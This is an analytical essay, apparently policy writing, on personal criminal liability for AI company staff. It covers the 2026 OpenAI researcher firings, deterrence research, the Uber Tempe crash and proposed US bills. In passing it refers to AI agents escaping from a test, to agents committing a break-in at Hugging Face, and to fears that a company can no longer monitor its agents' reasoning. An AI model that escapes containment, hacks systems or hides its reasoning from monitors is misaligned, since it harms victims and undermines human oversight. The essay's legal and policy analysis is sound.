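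The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything (Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

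OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It says the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) quotes the statement at length but does not describe the further breach.

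Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control what information employees share outside it, especially during a security investigation, but it can also enforce a rule against critics while ignoring it for everyone else. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't tell which happened. The commentator thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while OpenAI's staff had not commented.

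SB 53 would probably not protect what they told METR. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify if they disclosed a specific and substantial danger, and OpenAI would then bear the heavy burden of proof.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. Whatever the truth about the dismissals, a safety officer thinking of calling an outside evaluator now has a reason to hesitate.

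### Punishing silence

Fear of losing a job is not a defence to a crime, because duress in English and American law requires a threat of death or serious injury. This seems fair when the crime is lying. A person can keep quiet without falsifying a report, and a safety lead who can't honestly sign one can refuse. They may lose their job for refusing, but most people would accept that as the alternative to deceiving a regulator about something that might kill people.

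Silence is a harder case than concealment. Someone who reports outside the company may lose their salary and equity, face a lawsuit over confidential information, and struggle to find work in an industry with few employers. Legal protection helps, but usually only after years of litigation. The case for liability is that senior safety officers are well paid and often highly employable, and that the people who may die have no say in the matter.

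American criminal law mostly avoids the problem by not punishing pure silence. Where a duty to act exists, as in the German and Japanese cases, an employee could usually meet it by warning someone inside the organisation who has the power to stop the danger. This also carries some risk for the employee, but much less than going to the authorities.

A legislature that wanted to require outside reports could copy the rules on reporting child abuse. California's teachers and doctors must report suspected abuse, can go to jail for up to six months if they don't, and are immune from liability for reporting it. They also know whom to call. AI safety staff have no comparable immunity, and it would be unfair to punish them for silence without first granting it.

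### Resigning and reporting outside

Resigning ends the duties that come with the job, but only from that day. Matsumura had left his post more than nine years before the patient died, and the court still found him guilty. A safety lead who quits before the sign-off is in a far better position than one who signs and quits a week later. Under *Miller*, the English case about a squatter who left his mattress smouldering, a lead who helped to create a danger might have to warn people about it even after leaving. American conspiracy law is stricter. A conspirator cannot escape responsibility for what the others do next just by staying away, and has to take some positive step to withdraw, such as telling them or the police.

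Promptly telling a federal authority prevents a charge of misprision, but telling a journalist does not. A report made in time to someone with the power to stop a release may also satisfy a duty to act. A report does not excuse an earlier false statement, though it may persuade prosecutors not to bring charges.

Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation by their employers, not from prosecution, so someone who helped to hide a danger risks criminal charges by revealing it. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told US authorities how the Swiss bank helped Americans evade tax, but he was less open about his own work for one wealthy client. A judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison in 2009, and three years later the tax authority paid him a $104 million reward. Prosecutors said they probably would not have charged him if he had told them about the client.

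## Would punishing individuals make deployment safer

Most supporters of personal criminal liability think it would make AI deployment safer. But penalties for people who approve AI systems could backfire by making them less willing to report problems. Bradley Birkenfeld went to prison after telling American authorities how UBS helped clients evade taxes, and his sentence may have persuaded other bankers to keep quiet when prosecutors wanted them to come forward. Someone who lies to a regulator about a lethal model may still deserve prison, even if the sentence deters nobody.

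They rely on four claims:

- Fines on a company hardly affect the people who make its decisions.
- The threat of prison does affect them.
- They can tell a dangerous system from a safe one in time to act.
- Prosecutors will charge whoever made the decision, even if someone else is easier to convict.

Punishing individuals would make deployment safer only if the people facing prison can recognise a dangerous model and are the ones who decide whether to deploy it. Executives who fear prison but can't recognise a dangerous model will block good models along with bad ones. If prosecutors charge the wrong person, the people who decide have little to fear.

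### Fines on the company

Tsetis calls corporate fines "just another line item" and says AI leaders can make billions from a decision without any personal risk. California's SB 53 supports the point about fines, since its maximum penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. Even a large fine may leave the people responsible unpunished. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay British authorities about £500 million over bribery, and two years later the Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation of individuals without charging anyone.

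Fines work in some industries. The economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that in the year after a regulator fined an American pulp or paper mill, water pollution violations by mills across the state fell by about two thirds, mostly because the fine deterred other mills. Another economist, Matthew Johnson, found that when the US workplace safety agency issued a press release about a company's penalties, safety at nearby workplaces in the same industry improved as much as it would have with 210 extra inspections.

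Mills and factories have inspectors and rules that managers can look up. AI companies mostly have neither, so AI fines may be ineffective more because they are small and rare than because companies pay them instead of individuals. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales, which its board would probably notice.

### The threat of prison

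According to Tsetis, legal responsibility for Nutrafol's supplements meant losing sleep, looking for risks that no checklist covered, and trying to hear about problems early. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the law in that industry. Under the *Park* doctrine, ignorance is no defence, so executives have a reason to want to hear bad news. Tsetis's proposed rule for AI, however, depends mostly on what leaders knew, so it gives them a reason to avoid bad news.

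The economist Dean Baker, writing in Common Dreams, wants Sam Altman, Elon Musk and their peers to understand that they could spend much of the rest of their lives in prison. He compares testing AI without proper safeguards to drunk driving.

The history of drink-driving laws only partly supports the idea that the threat of punishment makes people act more safely. When Britain introduced roadside breath tests in 1967, deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by about two thirds, according to the sociologist H. Laurence Ross. Much of the gain faded within a few years as drivers learned how rarely the police tested anyone. In a 2013 review of research on crime in general, the criminologist Daniel Nagin likewise concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence.

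By that standard the threat to executives is weak. Prosecutors rarely use the *Park* doctrine and don't appear to have used Britain's offence for reckless bankers at all. South Korea has prosecuted more often. Its labour ministry counted 644 deaths in workplace accidents in 2022, when the Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect, and 589 in 2024, a fall of about 9%. But construction, where many of these deaths happen, was in a slump for part of that time.

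Few studies isolate the effect of prison on managers, because few managers are imprisoned. In a 1996 study, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson asked business students how likely they would be to fix prices or break emission limits in various situations. Threats of punishment influenced students who saw little wrong with the act, while those who thought it immoral mostly refused whatever the penalty. Most people don't consider it immoral to release a model after an ambiguous test, so the threat of punishment might have some effect on that decision.

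The closest thing to an official test is a 2020 review of Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which names a person responsible for each part of a bank's business. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found that the regime had helped senior people take more responsibility, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of the firms the PRA surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour.

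That figure deserves some suspicion. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the PRA surveyed 120 of roughly 1,500 firms, or 8%. The firms were also describing their own conduct to their regulator, and everyone Reid interviewed about the regime asked to remain anonymous.

The review is better evidence for making named people responsible than for imprisoning them. The PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for day-to-day supervision and accepts that enforcement cases take a long time (Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020)). Banks said the regime broadly works but involves too much paperwork, according to Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability*. The government and regulators now want to halve the burden while keeping individuals accountable (HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*). An AI regulator could also require companies to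 record who is responsible for what, without creating new crimes.

### Judging a model in time

A driver can judge the risk of driving by counting drinks, while the safety lead in the invented example had only one ambiguous trial to go on. Threatening someone in the safety lead's position with prosecution changes how cautious they are, but doesn't help them tell which models are dangerous.

How cautious they become depends on what they have to gain. Suppose that a release is worth $1 billion to the public and that a disaster would cost $50 billion. The public should want the release if the chance of disaster, p, is below 1/50, or 2%. The person who decides does a different sum. Say they gain G from the release, and that after a disaster they face a chance q of a conviction they would pay L to avoid. A purely selfish person would then release the model if

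p < G / (q × L)

Suppose a person who permits a disaster has a 10% chance of being punished, and the punishment would be as bad for them as losing $20 million. Even if disaster were certain, the expected penalty would be only $2 million, so the threat never stops a chief executive whose shares would rise by $10 million. If the shares were cancelled after a disaster, the threat would stop the executive only when the chance of disaster was above 83%. A safety officer who gains $4,000 from a smooth launch would block any release with more than a 0.2% chance of disaster, even if the chance was only 0.5% and the public ought to want the release. An official gains nothing from a launch, so any risk at all is a reason to refuse.

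These numbers are invented, and real people care about strangers and their own reputations. Still, a law that sets the same sentence for both could easily be too weak for the executive and too harsh for the safety officer.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed, but her phone was streaming a television show. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road.

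An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg. When police drove the same car at the site in the same lighting, an officer spotted a colleague from 637 feet away, almost ten seconds away at Vasquez's speed. But that officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for someone. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The harder part for Vasquez was staying alert on a route she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode.

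The NTSB's full report also describes a series of choices by Uber:

- The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its mind about whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. With each change it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.
- When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held off braking for a second. Uber had built in that delay because it worried about false alarms. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.
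- In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars.
- Managers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year, yet investigators found no sign that anyone had checked video of Vasquez before the crash.
- Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause, along with weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company (ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*).

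The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In March 2019 she cleared the company without giving reasons, and her letter doesn't mention Uber's managers (Polk, 2019). The local prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

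Vasquez was at fault for watching television at the wheel, and the NTSB's findings don't excuse it. But a case against a manager would have had some chance of success, because American courts consider whether the final act was foreseeable. The company had just caught 18 operators on their phones, so it could foresee that another would do the same.

Uber changed its practices long before anyone faced a charge. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, supervised operators differently, and limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Uber did not yet know that it would escape prosecution, so fear of a charge may have helped. But the governor acted within days, while the criminal case took five years to reach a plea from the car's operator, who had the least power to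 change anything.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discussed the Tempe crash before prosecutors had charged anyone. It describes a moral crumple zone as a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

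Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the core. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and managers had known for weeks about the faulty equipment that set off the accident.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. When the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the facts came out slowly, after investigators had already traced the fault to the machine, and because the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. So operators are most at risk of blame after a sudden, famous accident that they seem to have been able to stop. Elish is writing about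 public opinion, mostly American, and not about criminal law, but prosecutors and jurors see the same news coverage as the rest of the public.

In an AI company, the nearest human might be the engineer on duty when agents escape from a test, or a contractor who reviews flagged chats. Outside the company, it might be a user who clicks "approve" on hundreds of steps an agent proposes. Italy's new offence already applies to some of these users. The hypothetical safety lead fits Elish's description less well, because the lead had the power to stop the release and broke the company's rule. But if the chief executive had been pressing for a launch all month, convicting the lead would leave the next lead under the same pressure.

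Supporters can reply that this is a reason to choose defendants better, starting with the most senior executives, as *Park* and the Korean Act do. That works if legislators accept convicting a chief executive who knew little, which is easier to defend when the penalty is a fine rather than prison.

### Recruitment, refusals and missing reports

Personal liability might also deter good candidates for safety jobs. The PRA's review found that the bankers' regime had some unintended consequences, including a lack of diversity in recruitment (DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*). Perhaps banks preferred candidates who had already held a similar post. Banks still fill the jobs, but AI companies have fewer candidates to choose from. The candidates who worry most about prison may also be the most conscientious, and if they decline, the job would go to someone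 less cautious.

Whether punishing individuals makes deployment safer depends a good deal on the offence, because the offence affects who refuses the job. Losing candidates who are put off by a law against lying to regulators does no harm, but losing those who fear prosecution for something a model did that nobody foresaw probably does.

Vague criminal liability can make officials too cautious, as Italy's former crime of abuse of office may have done. The offence existed for decades, and prosecutors opened thousands of investigations a year that mostly ended without a trial. Mayors complained of *paura della firma*, the fear of signing, and said that officials delayed harmless permits to protect themselves. Parliament abolished the offence in 2024, though critics said the repeal left some real favouritism unpunished. If the mayors were right, a threat that rarely ends in prison can still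 change behaviour, which supports the case for deterrence, but in Italy it changed behaviour for the worse. A clear offence limited to officials who knowingly let a lethal danger through should frighten fewer people.

Fear of punishment can also stop people from reporting mistakes, and the best evidence for this comes from aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics. The aviation regulator agrees not to fine people or suspend their licences over a mistake if they report it within ten days. NASA runs the scheme because crews did not trust an earlier version run by the regulator.

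Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected aviation staff who reported incidents. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged controllers over a 1998 near-collision on a runway at Schiphol, and a representative of the profession later said that incident reports had fallen by half. More reports don't prove that flying became safer, but people can't fix problems they don't know about.

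These schemes, often called blame-free, still allow some punishment. The American protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and Denmark made it an offence not to report. An AI law could similarly protect staff who promptly report an escaped agent and punish those who hide one. The timing of prosecutions matters too. OpenAI let outside researchers onto its premises after the Hugging Face break-in. Now that Arizona has opened a criminal investigation, lawyers at any AI company would probably advise against allowing such access.

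### The proposals of 2026

Baker thinks prosecutors can use existing law. He doesn't trust President Trump's appointees to regulate AI or to prosecute AI cases in the public interest, so he relies on the states and on civil suits. That doesn't close the gaps in existing law, especially for break-ins that AI agents commit without any human intending them. Tsetis wants personal consequences but leaves it to others to decide whether they should be civil or criminal.

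In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI chatbots contribute to crimes, though he conceded that you "can't lock up a company behind bars" (WLRN, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026). Nobody had drafted the bill by then, but CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that it would target companies with "practical control" over a model's design, training, deployment and safety settings. They could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension from doing business in Florida. Legislators can't consider the bill before March without a special session.

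The proposal's reach will depend on its wording. CBS News describes it as covering an AI product that "participates" in a crime, while FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) describes products that people use to facilitate crimes. A chatbot that corrects the spelling in a fraudster's email facilitates a crime. If that is enough, every large AI company would be committing offences daily, and prosecution would depend on whom the attorney general chose to charge.

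Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in the autumn. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Murphy says the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Including developers who had "reason to know" also weakens the incentive to stay ignorant. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley predicts only that companies that expected to be liable would "maybe" pay "a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents.

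A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would ban superintelligence and require federal approval for advanced models, and some company decision-makers who recklessly violated it could get up to 20 years in prison (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). This offence would be clearer than most because an executive can easily tell whether a model has been approved. Both bills, like Grassley's whistleblower bill, will lapse in January unless they pass before then.

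Slabe would charge the company rather than individuals. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed it, internally or publicly. The company would then be guilty unless it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken reasonable precautions. The proposal is modelled on Britain's 2023 offence of failing to prevent fraud, which puts the burden on the company because the company has the evidence.

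Slabe also considers law professor Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own, as courts do with employees' conduct. Slabe objects that a company's safeguards would then make no difference to its guilt, and that courts would have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harm, which are expensive to prove. He expects few convictions under the offence he proposes, but he thinks it would be valuable for changing what companies do and for bringing public trials that examine their safeguards.

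| Proposal | The three killings in the invented example | A break-in like the one at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | The company, if a court finds that its model took part in the crime | Unclear, since an agent acting alone may commit no crime |
| Hawley and Murphy | Nobody, because the bill is about hacking | The developer, if it had reason to know what its agents could do and lacked reasonable safeguards |
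| Sanders and Casar | Decision-makers, if they recklessly released the model without a required approval | Decision-makers, if they recklessly developed the model without a required approval |
| Slabe | The company, unless it proves reasonable precautions | The company, on the same terms, if the damage passes the threshold |

Slabe's offence deals best with the invented example. Nobody has to work out which employee knew what, and a company that ignored its own rule about delay would struggle to prove that its precautions were reasonable. The offence's weakness, which Tsetis complains about, is that the company pays while the person who signed keeps the job, unless the board decides otherwise.

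### Damages, bans and licences

The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely on civil law. In Slabe's summary, Weil would have the law treat developing the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals, so a company would pay for any damage its systems did, however careful it had been. Such a rule gives companies no reason to avoid finding out about risks, because their liability doesn't depend on what they knew. Courts also wouldn't have to decide how a competent safety lead should respond to ambiguous test results.

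Strict liability also has limits. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, and a smaller company that depends on a larger one will often do the same. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so liability for the worst disasters would deter it no more than the threat of bankruptcy would. Weil has suggested compulsory insurance, and extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Slabe objects that damages only move money between two parties and don't condemn anyone.

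Bans on holding office are a middle option between damages and prison. A British court can bar someone from running any company for up to 15 years after a serious crime connected with managing one, and American judges can bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as officers of public companies. Unlike a fine, a ban removes the person from decisions, and it may hurt a wealthy executive more. An AI regulator with a similar power could act on the civil standard of proof, though it would need a clear list of grounds for the same reason that criminal offences need clear definitions.

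Regulators who issue licences can act on failures that don't lead to a criminal conviction. After the Court of Appeal quashed Honey Rose's manslaughter conviction, her profession's regulator still suspended her for nine months. AI safety officers don't belong to a licensed profession, so they can't be suspended this way. Licensing the company, as Sanders and Casar propose, would let a regulator act as quickly as Arizona's governor did in Tempe. However, a regulator may hesitate to shut down a system that hospitals and millions of other users depend on.

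Legislators could also write a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who follows certain steps. Under Delaware company law, for example, directors are personally liable for paying unlawful dividends, but a director who voted against the payment can avoid liability by having the dissent recorded in the minutes. An AI version might protect an officer who objected in writing, before the release, to someone who could stop it. Staff would then be tempted to object to everything, so the law should require specific reasons, such as a named test result and what would resolve the concern. A written objection also means the chief executive can't later claim not to have known. The safe harbour should not protect anyone who then helped to mislead a regulator.

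### Who pays the fine

A fine deters an employee very little if the employer pays it. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware lets a company cover an employee's legal costs, settlements and even criminal fines if the employee acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. A safety lead who broke a company rule but perhaps no law might well qualify for this coverage.

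Britain is stricter, in that a company can't pay a director's criminal fine or the cost of a defence that ends in conviction. But the ban covers only directors, so a safety lead who is not on the board would fall outside it.

Many companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which typically pays for lawyers until a final judgment establishes a deliberate crime. Courts often refuse to enforce cover for the fine itself, at least where the defendant meant to break the law or was reckless. It is less certain whether they would refuse for offences that need no guilty mind, which a careful officer has most reason to insure against.

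Legislators who want individuals to bear their own fines can bar employers and insurers from covering them. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which punishes bribery of foreign officials, forbids companies to pay their employees' fines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids the firms it regulates to pay the penalties it imposes on their employees. New Zealand voids insurance against workplace safety fines, so Tony Gibson, the former port chief, could not have insured against his.

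The main practical difference between prison and the other penalties in this debate is that nobody can insure against it. A company can still make prison less of a threat to an employee by paying for the best lawyers and keeping a job open. A law that stops employers from paying fines should still let them pay for lawyers. A chief executive can afford a long trial, but a salaried safety officer without that help might plead guilty to a charge that a jury would have rejected.
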